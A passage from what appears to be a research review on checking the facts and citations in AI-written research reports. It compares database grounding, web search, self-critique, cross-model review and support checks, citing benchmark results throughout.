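| DeepSeek | 25 | 76% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 76% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37 | 72% | 9% |
| Doubao | 81 | 70% | 9% |
| Grok 4 | 47 | 62% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 61% | 11% |
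| Perplexity | 61 | 59% | 15% |

The reports date from August to November 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about the systems now on sale. The more lasting result is that "Unknown" was more common than "Wrong" for every system. Wang and colleagues conclude that weakly grounded claims are the greater risk. However, some of the "Unknown" statements may be well grounded in sources that the agent failed to find, and the SMIC case shows that the line between the two labels is uncertain.

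The table gives little support for their further suggestion that a system may have to trade accuracy against the number of statements it makes. Gemini made the most statements and was among the most accurate. DeepSeek had the fewest wrong statements per report, at 1.8, but only because it made so few statements. Its share of wrong statements was higher than that of OpenAI, Gemini or Manus.

### Using the checks as training data

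The Chinese company StepFun uses a similar process to train a model that writes reports. Its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a team of five agents that checks paragraphs:

1. The extract agent breaks the paragraph into points to verify, such as dates, places and figures.
2. The plan agent decides which points need checking and what kind of source would settle each.
3. The verify agent searches and compares several sources.
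4. The replan agent reviews what the search has found and changes the plan. If an official document has already settled two of the points, for instance, it can drop the searches for them.
5. The report agent labels each point "support", "refute" or "doubtful" and attaches the evidence.

The replan agent is the main difference from a fixed pipeline. SAFE can run follow-up searches, but it checks each claim separately, so it can't use evidence found for one claim to avoid a search for the next.

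StepFun records everything the agents do, and another model checks whether the conclusion on each point follows from its evidence. StepFun discards the records that fail this check and uses the rest to train a single model with 32 billion parameters to check facts while researching and writing. If this works, users would not have to pay for five agents on every report.

The filter tests whether a conclusion fits the evidence the agents collected, but it doesn't test whether they collected the right evidence. If they found one study showing a 6-point drop in blood pressure and missed five showing a 2-point drop, the record would still be consistent and could enter the training data. StepFun's model scored 61.42 out of 100 on ResearchRubrics, a test of whole research reports. That score also reflects the model's planning, searching and writing, so it doesn't show how much the model gained from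 learning to verify.

### Results that no search can find

Generated research papers often report new experiments, and other publications can't confirm those results. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFact-Eval works like a literature reviewer and can't run experiments. To verify a claim in an AI-written paper that a new method solved 71% of a set of problems, a checker needs the code and a record of the run.

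*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. An agent that can only search should answer "inconclusive" when a result exists only in the document. A checker that merges that label with "contradictory" will flag the result as if it were an error.

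## Does a checker need evidence from outside the model?

The usual objection to self-checks is that a model shouldn't judge its own output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such checks measure "internal model states" and not truth. They say that if a model learned an error in training, all its samples will repeat it.

This objection runs together three things that a checker may share with the writer model:

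- The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they store whatever the model has learned. A checker with the same weights may share the writer's false beliefs.
- The context includes the draft and the reasoning behind it if the checker works in the same conversation. The checker may then carry on in the same direction.
- The writer may have had no outside evidence, and the checker may have none either. It then has only its weights and its context to go on.

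Suppose a model invents the Okafor and Lind paper and then rereads its draft in the same conversation. The writer and checker then share the same context, weights and evidence. Pasting the draft into a new conversation changes the context, and pasting it into another developer's model changes the weights as well. Letting the first model query Crossref changes only the evidence. These remedies differ in price, so it matters which change helps the checker catch the invented paper.

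### The same weights with and without search

*CiteCheck*, published in May 2026, includes baselines that differ mainly in whether the model could search the web. Three models each sorted 792 physics references into correct ones, real works with wrong details, and works that don't exist, once from memory and once with web search. The label definitions were the same both times, but the search prompt also included an instruction to treat anything the model couldn't verify as fabricated. GPT-4o-mini had made all the errors, so no model was judging its own text.

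The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Model | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.1 | 78.3 |

Search added between 10 and 23 points, while putting 27 worked examples in the prompt instead added only 5 to 7. Gemini was the weakest of the three models from memory, but with search it did better than Claude did from memory, even when Claude had the examples (73.7). On this task, access to evidence mattered more than the choice of model. CiteAudit doesn't say whether the chatbots it tested could search, so its comparison with them couldn't show this.

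The full CiteCheck system scored 88.7, which was 7.5 points higher than Claude with ordinary web search. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, so the gain came from how the system gathered and used evidence. A program searches arXiv, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex in turn, and GPT-5.4 searches the web if none returns a good match. Claude then rates how well the reference matches the record, from 0 to 10. A rating of 7.25 or more means "correct", and a rating below 1.25 means "nonexistent". If an identifier leads to a paper with a very different title, a second call to Claude reviews the verdict.

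The scholarly databases explain only part of the system's score. The system scored 81.7 without the web search, about the same as Claude with ordinary search, and 84.7 without the second review.

Evidence helped most with small errors, such as a year that is off by one, which a model needs the record to notice. From memory, Claude already had an F1 score of 82.1 for nonexistent works, some of which a model might suspect from an odd title, such as one that mentioned a "HelioTrace Method". For real works with wrong details, Claude scored 58.2 from memory, 74.3 with search and 81.7 as part of CiteCheck.

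### A database compared with self-criticism

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, July 2026) compared outside evidence directly with two kinds of self-check. The study concerns facts about chemicals, not references, but a molecular formula, like a DOI, has one right value that a database usually holds, and models get it wrong mostly for rare items. Without any check, the models made no errors in the formulas of well-known compounds but got 58% of the formulas wrong for the most recent ones, which included new drugs such as lenacapavir.

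The researchers gave 528 prompts to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, and ran each condition three times. In the main condition, a program extracts each checkable claim from the answer. For example, if the model gives a formula for the antibiotic ampicillin, the program compares it with the formula in PubChem, a public database of chemicals. The answer stands unless the formulas differ, in which case the program gives the model the database's formula and asks it to answer again. The program similarly checks claims about a material's formation energy (the energy change when it forms from its elements) and a crystal's space group (a label for its symmetry).

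The two self-checks, self-critique and Chain-of-Verification, used no tools. The table shows the percentage of errors among answers that gave a readable value.

| Method | Molecular formula | Formation energy | Space group | Model calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 22% | 31% | 6% | 1 |
| Self-critique | within 1 point of no check | 38% | within 1 point of no check | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 19% | 29.5% | 6% | 4 |
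| Database check | 4% | 24% | no significant change | 1.75 |

The database check cut errors in formulas by more than four-fifths and used fewer model calls than either self-check, Chain-of-Verification or self-critique. Chain-of-Verification closed none of the gaps. Self-critique made formation energies less accurate, changing 55 right answers to wrong ones and correcting only 35 wrong ones.

The rise from 31% to 38% may be partly due to formatting. In about a quarter of the Chain-of-Verification answers, the model wrote negative energies with a typographic minus sign that the grading program misread. Polat and colleagues corrected for this in the Chain-of-Verification figure above but not in the published self-critique figure. The problem doesn't affect formulas, where self-critique made almost no difference.

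The paper attributes the gain to "external truth" and not to the extra turn. That is a fair reading of the formula results, but the two conditions differ both in access to the database and in how errors are identified. In the database condition, a program decides which claims are wrong, while in self-critique the model decides without the database. No condition let a model consult the database and judge its own answer, as a self-check with search would.

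### Finding an error and repairing it

Polat and colleagues break the effect of a check into parts with this formula:

e1 = e0 × (1 − rd × rp) + (1 − e0) × φ × ρ

- e0 is the share of answers that are wrong before the check, and e1 is the share that are wrong after it.
- rd is detection recall, the probability that the checker flags a wrong answer.
- rp is repair success, the probability that a flagged wrong answer becomes right.
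- φ is the false alarm rate, the probability that the checker flags a right answer.
- ρ is the probability that a right answer turns wrong when the model rewrites it after a false alarm.

The first term covers wrong answers that stay wrong because the checker missed them or the repair failed, and the second, right answers that the check makes wrong.

For molecular formulas, e0 was 0.22, rd was 0.82 and rp was 0.97. The check fixed 79.5% of the wrong answers (0.82 × 0.97) and left 20.5% of them wrong. Multiplying 20.5% by e0 gives an error rate of 4.5%, close to the 4% observed. This calculation omits the second term, which was small. In the pooled results, the check fixed 86 answers and spoiled 6.

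Once the program supplied the right value, the model corrected 80% to 97% of the flagged errors across all three kinds of claim. Detection rates varied more, from 19% for formation energies to 94%. For formation energies, an initial error rate of 31% and a detection rate of 19% give a final error rate of 25% or 26% under the formula, depending on the repair rate. The observed rate was 24%. Qwen3-235B got 59% of its formation energies wrong, but the program caught none of the 57 errors it could have caught, so checking barely reduced the model's error rate.

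The researchers then tried to detect more errors using a signal that needs no outside evidence. When the program found no error, they checked whether eight samples from the model disagreed, much as SelfCheckGPT does. Detection of wrong formation energies rose from 19% to about 94%, but the final error rate did not improve.

One reason is that the new flags came without a reference value. The model could only try again, and just 46% of the flagged answers it rewrote came out right. The other reason is that the signal barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's formation energies, including 94% of the correct ones. If it behaved that way for every model and 46% of the flagged wrong answers were repaired, rewriting would fix 0.31 × 0.94 × 0.46, or about 13% of all answers. It would also spoil 0.69 × 0.94 × ρ of them, where ρ is the share of flagged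 right answers that turn wrong when rewritten. The harm would cancel the benefit if ρ were about one in five.

Detecting an error does not always require evidence, though. The researchers also compared several detectors on the same unchecked answers.

| Detector | Formula errors caught | Precision | Formation-energy errors caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with databases | 92% | 51% | 31% | 55% |
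| Strong model without tools | 71% | 86% | 53% | 53% |
| Disagreement among eight samples | 85% | 40% | 67% | 36% |

The model without tools caught fewer wrong formulas than the program but raised far fewer false alarms. For formation energies, both methods without evidence caught more errors than the program, which often failed to extract the value from the text.

These results also weaken Liu and colleagues' argument that samples will all repeat a learned error. On rare compounds, the samples usually gave different wrong formulas, and disagreement exposed 86% of the errors. Samples are more likely to all repeat a mistake when the training text points to one wrong answer. In the VeriHarness study, all ten attempts did sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

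A person checking a reference list can often look up a flagged work themselves, so a flag without a correction can be enough. A system that rewrites references automatically also needs the bibliographic record, because without it the model may replace one invented reference with another.

### Why GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gained so little

Nearly all the improvement in formulas came from two of the four models.

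| Model | Wrong formulas before | After the database check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |

Polat and colleagues say that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost no errors left to remove. That is convincing for GPT-5.5 but less so for Claude Sonnet 5. At the average detection and repair rates, an initial error rate of 10% should have fallen to about 2%, so the program probably missed most of Sonnet's errors. Formatting alone can cause such misses. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, and the check corrected none of them because the model had written them with subscript characters that the program couldn't read.

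The check also appeared to help both models on questions about the half-lives of isotopes, where they made more mistakes. Claude's accuracy rose from 88% to 99% and GPT-5.5's from 82% to 93%, although neither gain was clearly statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. On physical constants, both models started at 100% and fell to 97% and 94% because false alarms led them to change correct answers.

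A database check would therefore help a strong model little with famous papers, which it already cites correctly. It could help much more with recent and obscure papers.

Evidence also has to be available and bear on the claim that matters. In one test, the researchers put facts from a live database search into the prompt before the model answered. The search found all 141 compounds, and formula errors almost disappeared. It found only 23 of the 101 materials with a formation energy, and errors there stayed at about a third. In another test, 52 tasks required a result that depended on a checkable fact, such as a molar mass calculated from a formula. Checking only the fact barely changed accuracy (83% before, 80% after), because the errors could also be in the arithmetic. Checking the calculated result as well raised accuracy to 90%.

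### When the writer chooses its own tests

An agent that checks its own work with tools has the same weights and context it had when writing, but it can gather new evidence. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues studied ten such agents in September 2026. The agents did command-line tasks, not citation checks.

In one example, an agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start. When the agent tested it with a full database address, the script failed with an error that the database "db:5432" did not exist, because it had used part of the address as the database's name. The agent might never have noticed this by rereading its code.

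For each task, the researchers identified the first complete solution, rebuilt the state of the computer at that moment, and ran the official test on it to compare the result with the agent's own conclusion. The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time, and when they reported an error they were right 92.7% of the time. But they detected only 61.4% of the wrong solutions and repaired only 49.4% of the errors they detected.

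When an agent's checks found no error, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time. That figure depends heavily on how many solutions were wrong before checking. The published averages imply that only about 30% of first solutions were right, so passing the checks did make a solution more likely to be right. If the same agents checked a draft in which 90% of the claims were right, a claim that passed would be right about 95% of the time.

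The agents could test their work but often chose tests that their solution would pass. A search agent can make the same mistake with a reference if it searches only for the title and never compares the author names. Training can improve how agents choose tests. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model take over after a weaker one had finished a solution, then trained the weaker model on how the stronger one checked and repaired it. The success rate of Qwen3.5-27B rose from 46% to 63% with the same tools.

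### A new conversation with the same model

The evidence that a fresh context helps is more limited than the advice's popularity suggests. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) used 30 Korean texts, a mix of computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts and planted the errors. It then reviewed them under different conditions, without outside evidence. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added models from other developers as reviewers.

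| Reviewer | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 27.1 |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | 21.7 |
| Claude, new conversation | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0 |

A review in a new conversation did only 1.5 points better than the first review in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. The reviewer in the new conversation also couldn't see the original request, so the two reviews differed in more than conversation history. A second review in the original conversation did worse than a review in a new one, and this result is clearer. A user who wants another opinion from the same model is better off starting a new conversation.

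This fits the 2023 Chain-of-Verification experiments, where hiding the draft also improved the answers modestly. Song could not confirm that the records of Claude's reviews were unedited model output, and excluded one set for that reason.

### A different model

GPT-5.4 scored 3.5 points higher than Claude in a new conversation, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The two models found partly different errors. One review by each model yielded 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. But one review by each was not significantly better than two by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because the scoring program looked for keywords from descriptions written in Korean, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that run were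 in English.

A second model has its own gaps in knowledge. Song counted 136 false alarms in which another developer's model reported that a feature or tool mentioned in Claude's text did not exist. GPT-5.1 made a similar mistake when it rejected references to papers published after its training.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared many more pairs of models. They had 37 openly available models solve problems, and had models judge one another's answers without tools. They measured

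gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

If 60% of a model's answers are right, but 75% of those a checker accepts are right, the checker's gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when a model checked itself, larger when a related model checked it, and largest when the checker came from another family. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while writing a solution. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and in 1% to 2% of those by older models.

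The type of task also mattered. Checking helped less with factual questions than with mathematics and logic, because confirming a fact from memory, including a fact about a reference, takes the same knowledge as stating it. A finished Sudoku, by contrast, is much easier to confirm than to solve.

A different model may seem to be a better checker partly because a strong model that checks other models' work is mostly checking weaker ones, whose errors may be easier to spot. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematical proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. Each model then judged its own solutions and those of the other two. The study did not involve citations, and the models had no outside evidence.

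All three models, including Claude, caught a larger share of the errors in Claude's proofs than in the others'. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share in Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's low rate on its own work is weak evidence of self-preference. The evidence was clearer for correct steps, where Gemini accepted 92.9% of those in its own proofs and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

Pandit and colleagues also report that each model judged its own steps more accurately than it wrote them, and they take this as grounds for optimism. But a judge that approves every step matches the writer's accuracy, so a model exceeds that accuracy whenever it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Claude came close to approving everything, since its scores imply that it passed about 97% of correct steps and caught only about 44% of wrong ones.

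*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and looked only at wrong answers. All six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after adjusting for how convincing each model's errors were to checkers in general.

Models may favour their own text because they recognise its style. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that models can pick out their own text, and that those better at this favour it more. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preference persists when the judge applies a list of specific criteria, and is stronger when the judge recognises the text as its own. A bare reference in a standard format has little style to recognise, so this bias probably matters more when a model judges prose.

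### Errors that different models share

Checking with a different model would help most if models made unrelated mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If two models both answered wrong at random, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time. According to Song, they did so about 60% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Better models may therefore be less useful for checking each other than their accuracy suggests.

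In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right for only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer to science questions even when both were confident, although the sample was small.

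Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often models would invent the same reference, because the tests offer only a few wrong options, while a model can invent any number of titles. Naser found that when several models gave the same title, the paper was nearly always real. Agreement between models is therefore decent evidence that a paper exists, but much weaker evidence for a claim about what the paper found, since a common misconception can mislead every model in the same way.

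### A same-model checker that can search

Of the three factors, evidence has the largest and most consistent effect on checks of references. A user who can make only one improvement should give the checker search before adding a second model. Using the same weights is not a serious obstacle when the checker has a bibliographic record to consult. For example, Rao and Callison-Burch's models corrected many of their own reference entries when they revised them against official records. *CiteCheck* replaced Claude with GPT-5.4 or Gemini as the judge, and the system still caught nearly all the nonexistent works. The choice of model mattered mainly for small errors in references to real works.

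Experience with terminal agents suggests that the model that wrote the document should not also decide what to look up. A program can run a fixed set of searches for each reference, and that model can then compare the results with the reference in a new conversation. A model from another developer could recheck claims that require judgment, such as whether a source supports a sentence, because self-preference and shared misreadings are more likely to affect these judgments.

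How much that second model would add is unknown, because no experiment has varied all three factors.

| Experiment | Weights | Context | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteCheck* baselines | Same in each comparison | Same except for search | Varied |
| Polat and colleagues | Same writer, but a program finds the errors | Varied in part | Varied |
| Luo and colleagues | Same | Same | Available throughout |
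| Song, Claude only | Same | Varied | None |
| Song, other models | Varied | New | None |
| Lu and colleagues | Varied | New | None |
| Pandit and colleagues | Varied | New | None |

Song calls for a study that varies the writer, the reviewer and the context independently. For citations, the study would need to vary the evidence too. Two models, A and B, would each write papers with references, and people would establish which references were wrong. Both models would then check both sets of papers, in the original conversation and in a new one, with and without retrieved records. To put B in A's context, the researchers would give B the full transcript of A's conversation. Giving both models the same records would keep their search skill from affecting the result.

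Because each model checks both sets, the researchers could separate self-preference from ability. Suppose A catches 80% of its own errors and 85% of B's, while B catches 70% of its own and 78% of A's. The effect of checking one's own text is

(80 + 70 − 85 − 78) ÷ 2 = −6.5 percentage points.

Each checker and each writer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so differences in the checkers' skill and in the difficulty of the writers' errors cancel out if their effects are additive. If the −6.5 shrank to zero once both models had the records, a second model would be worth paying for only if it were the better checker. If the figure stayed at −6.5, even a second model of equal ability would catch errors that the writer keeps missing.

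## Is it enough that the cited source supports the claim?

A checker with access to outside evidence can check only whether the cited source supports a sentence, or it can also check whether the sentence is true. The argument for stopping at the source is that if each source supports its sentence, a reader who doubts a claim can open the cited page and find the support there. The task also has a clear end, and two people who read the same page will usually agree on what it contains. Some developers build this limit into their checkers. For example, *Dr.Credit* (2026), which presents a way to train research agents, uses a prompt that restricts the judge to the supplied sources and forbids it from judging their authority.

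Huang and colleagues, who built DeepFact-Eval, reply that the source may be outdated, disputed or one-sided, and that many sentences cite nothing.

*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that supports both sides of this question. A short 1980 letter reported that narcotic addiction was rare among hospital patients with no history of addiction. Later papers often cited it as evidence that opioids are not addictive. By 2017, fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the finding applied only to hospitals. A support check would flag a paper that dropped this limit, but it would pass one that described the letter accurately and ignored everything published since about people who take opioids at home.

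### From a sentence to a verdict

A support check has four steps:

1. The checker pairs each citation with the words it is meant to back.
2. It fetches the source.
3. It finds the passages that bear on the claim.
4. It judges whether they give the claim full, partial or no support.

Suppose the Okafor and Lind paper did find a fall of 6 points, but only in people who already had high blood pressure. The paper would then only partly support a draft that cites it for the effect of walking on everyone. If its subjects were swimmers, it would not support that claim at all.

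Researchers define partial support differently. In *SemanticCite* (2025), a citation has partial support if the source contains the core claim but the text leaves out an important qualification. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from earlier work, in which a source gives full support if it backs most of the statement and partial support if it backs more than half. On that scale, a sentence with one unsupported detail might still count as fully supported. Rates of full support are therefore hard to compare across studies.

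Dropped qualifications are also among the hardest errors to detect. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong citations into nine types and tested eight models on 1,453 examples. The models had the most trouble with types that depend on meaning, such as turning a finding about Twitter into one about all social media. Letting the models reason before answering raised their average score for naming the type of error by 13.0 points, but raised their score for separating right from wrong citations by only 1.4. The researchers gave the models the relevant passage each time, so the experiment tested only the last of the four steps.

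### RefLens

*RefLens* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) automates all four steps for academic papers. A "PDF Processor" agent extracts the citations and the reference list. A "Crawler" agent uses details such as the DOI to download the cited papers. The "Citation Verifier" then receives one citing sentence and the full text of the source in a single prompt, and copies verbatim the passages that support or contradict the sentence.

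Many systems give the model only the few passages that a search program ranks as most relevant. This takes less computation, but in the walking example the program might pick the passage with the 6 points and skip the one about who took part. RefLens avoids this by supplying the whole paper. If the model returns a passage that is invalid or doesn't exist, RefLens feeds it back to the model as an example of what not to do.

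For each citation, the user sees a card with the sentence, the verdict, the reasons for it and the copied passages. A "Reference Verifier" agent then combines the verdicts for each source and produces a guide to which sources the user should read. Quoting passages exactly lets a person review a verdict in seconds, but it doesn't guarantee that the verdict is correct, because a model can copy a passage accurately and misjudge what it proves.

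Lee and colleagues have not yet measured how often RefLens is right. They showed a demonstration to 35 students and researchers, who rated it 4.15 out of 5 on average for information quality and trust. The participants evidently liked the cards, but they could not know how many errors the system had missed.

### Where the check breaks down

A checker can't judge a source it can't open. RefLens does not bypass paywalls, though users can add papers they have obtained themselves. Free web pages can also be inaccessible. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to download 396,670 pages that search-equipped models had cited and obtained 58.3% of them. Forums and question-and-answer sites often blocked the program, so the downloaded pages were not a random sample.

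It is a mistake to treat a failed download as evidence against the citation. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) at first counted a citation as fabricated whenever a database refused a request because too many had arrived at once, which inflated the number of fabrications more than tenfold. The corrected program distinguishes "found", "not found" and "temporary failure", and only "not found" counts against the citation. An audit in *CompareDR* found that its language-model judge also made this mistake, sometimes lowering a report's score because it could not open a source.

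Hirsch and colleagues avoid the problem by reading the copies of pages stored in the research agent's own log. These copies also show what text the agent had when it wrote the sentence. The method works only if the log survives, and a reader who follows the link may still find that the page has changed.

Many checkers read only a paper's abstract, which may omit the figure that the sentence cites. Jeong's audit relied on titles and abstracts, so he had a judge recheck 149 citations against the full text. The judge found that 16.1% did not support the claim, close to the 15.9% in the main audit, so reading only abstracts doesn't seem to explain most of the outright failures. The full text could still change many verdicts from partial to full support, but Jeong doesn't report how often it did.

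Several sources can together support a sentence that none of them fully supports alone. The *Dr.Credit* prompt gives the example of a sentence saying that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, where one source gives the date and another the amount. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) judges each source separately, so it would count this sentence as two cases of partial support. It found full support for between 55% and 71% of claim-source pairs in reports from four commercial systems, and judging sources separately may have lowered those figures. *Dr.Credit* judges the sources both separately and together, which shows whether the sentence is supported and whether any citation contributes nothing.

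### Working links to pages that don't support the text

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested the citations in reports by 14 models. They gave each model web search and drew on a set of 130 research questions. A program then extracted every citation and scored it on three measures:

- "Link Works" is 1 if the page opens. Paywalled and blocked pages get 0, just like missing ones.
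- "Relevant Content" is 1 if a model judges that the page is on the same topic as the claim.
- "Fact Check" is 1 if a model judges that the page supports the facts in the claim, and 0 if the page contradicts them, lacks them or leaves them uncertain.

Despite its name, Fact Check tests only whether the cited source supports the claim. It gives a true claim 0 if the cited source doesn't support it, and it gives a false claim 1 if the claim was copied accurately from a bad source.

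For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. Fact Check scores were much lower, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 54%. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report, and their Fact Check scores ranged from 24% to 51%.

*CompareDR* contains an example of a cited page that is relevant but doesn't support the text. A report by Gemini described how a spinning cone column removes alcohol from wine, and gave the temperatures of its two stages. The study it cited is also about removing alcohol from wine, but it describes a different technology that has no moving parts and operates under different conditions. A reader who only glanced at the title would probably have accepted the citation.

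Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make before writing. The table shows the models' Fact Check scores.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

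Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers conclude that models lose track of which source contained what as they collect more material. The downward trend is clear, but its size is less certain. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's fall came at the two ends of the range, with a loss of only about 9 points between 10 and 100 calls. Some samples may also have been small. Claude's three scores at 10 calls are consistent with a sample of 39 citations, where chance alone could easily move a result by 10 points.

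The way the program pairs citations with sentences could also explain part of the fall. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If models write longer passages after more searching, the program will pair more sentences with a source that the model may have cited only for the last one.

Seo and colleagues found the opposite trend when they counted citations instead of searches. In answers with one to five citations, 33.7% misrepresented their source, compared with 28.2% in answers with more than 20. But they pooled ten models, so the trend may reflect which models cite most. Claude Sonnet, for instance, averaged 12.7 citations per answer and misrepresented only 13.1% of its sources. Neither study shows that asking a model for fewer citations would make them more accurate, but together they show that a long list of working links is little evidence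 that the sources support the text.

### Two judges and 4,649 citations

Jeong's audit covers citations by three models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) that used biomedical databases to answer open research questions. Of the 4,863 papers and trials they cited, only about 35 did not exist, so checking only that each source exists would have passed more than 99% of the citations.

The results were very different when GLM-5.1 judged whether the cited sources supported the claims. Of the 4,649 citations that could be judged, it found full support for 37.4%, partial support for 46.7% and no support for 15.9%. Jeong calls the last group "wrong-paper" citations. For example, one model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective and cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its text but gave the wrong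 identifier.

Jeong then had Claude Opus 4.7 judge the citations too.

| Verdict | GLM-5.1 as judge | Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 37.4% | about 60% |
| Partial support | 46.7% | 28.1% |
| Wrong paper | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The 60% is what remains after subtracting the other two figures. Jeong emphasises that the judges broadly agree about wrong papers, and both rank the three models in the same order. But they disagree much more about full support. One judge rates about four in ten of these citations as fully supported, and the other rates about six in ten that way.

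GLM-5.1 judged the other two models' citations more strictly than Opus did, but its own more leniently. It marked 56.7% of its own citations as wrong papers, while Opus marked 64.9%. This fits the evidence that models favour their own text, although the audit included only 97 citations from GLM-5.1.

A human check did not settle which judge was more accurate. A reader without medical training judged 50 citations, chosen to include many that the models had flagged or disagreed about. The reader flagged 6, Opus flagged 11, and GLM-5.1 flagged 18. Both models caught 5 of the reader's 6, so they agreed on blatant errors. The models may have been too strict about the other citations they flagged, or the reader may have accepted papers that were merely on the right topic. Jeong says only medical experts could tell.

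Checking a citation accurately requires pairing it with the claim it is meant to support. Because of a bug in the audit, the program extracted only a fragment of the reference instead of the claim for about 11% of citations. With no claim to assess, the judge tended to return "no support". Jeong corrected these cases before calculating the final rates.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of medical journals that put the rate of such errors by human writers at 25.4%, including 11.9% that were serious. The definitions differ too much to say whether people or models do better, but a checker still needs to read the sources behind human-written references too.

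### Which agent made the mistake?

Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents, and a citation can be lost whenever one agent passes work to another. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied in August 2026, "searchers" retrieve and summarise pages, "researchers" turn the results into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" directs the others and assembles the final report. One of the systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, also has a planner that writes an outline.

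To find out where, the researchers start with a sentence in the final report that its citations fail to support. They compare it with the material that the agent who wrote it had received, and look for four kinds of mistake:

- The material doesn't support the sentence, so the agent made something up.
- The material supports it, but only in a part that had no citation.
- The material had a citation, but the agent left it out.
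- The agent kept some of the necessary citations and dropped others.

If they find none of these, they move back to the agent that supplied the material and repeat the test.

In one example, a researcher agent wrote that the consulting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release. The press release includes the $1 billion but not the percentage. A support check against the press release alone would flag the percentage as unsupported. The trace shows that the agent took the percentage from other documents, so the fix is to add a citation.

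The method was applied to reports on 20 questions. Citation recall here means the share of sentences needing citations that have adequate ones, so an uncited claim counts as a failure.

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

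Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were lost or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which a reader can't open. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, mostly attached invented statistics to real sources. So the right response to a "no support" verdict can depend on the system. With AI-Q, it makes sense to search the log for the missing source before deleting the sentence.

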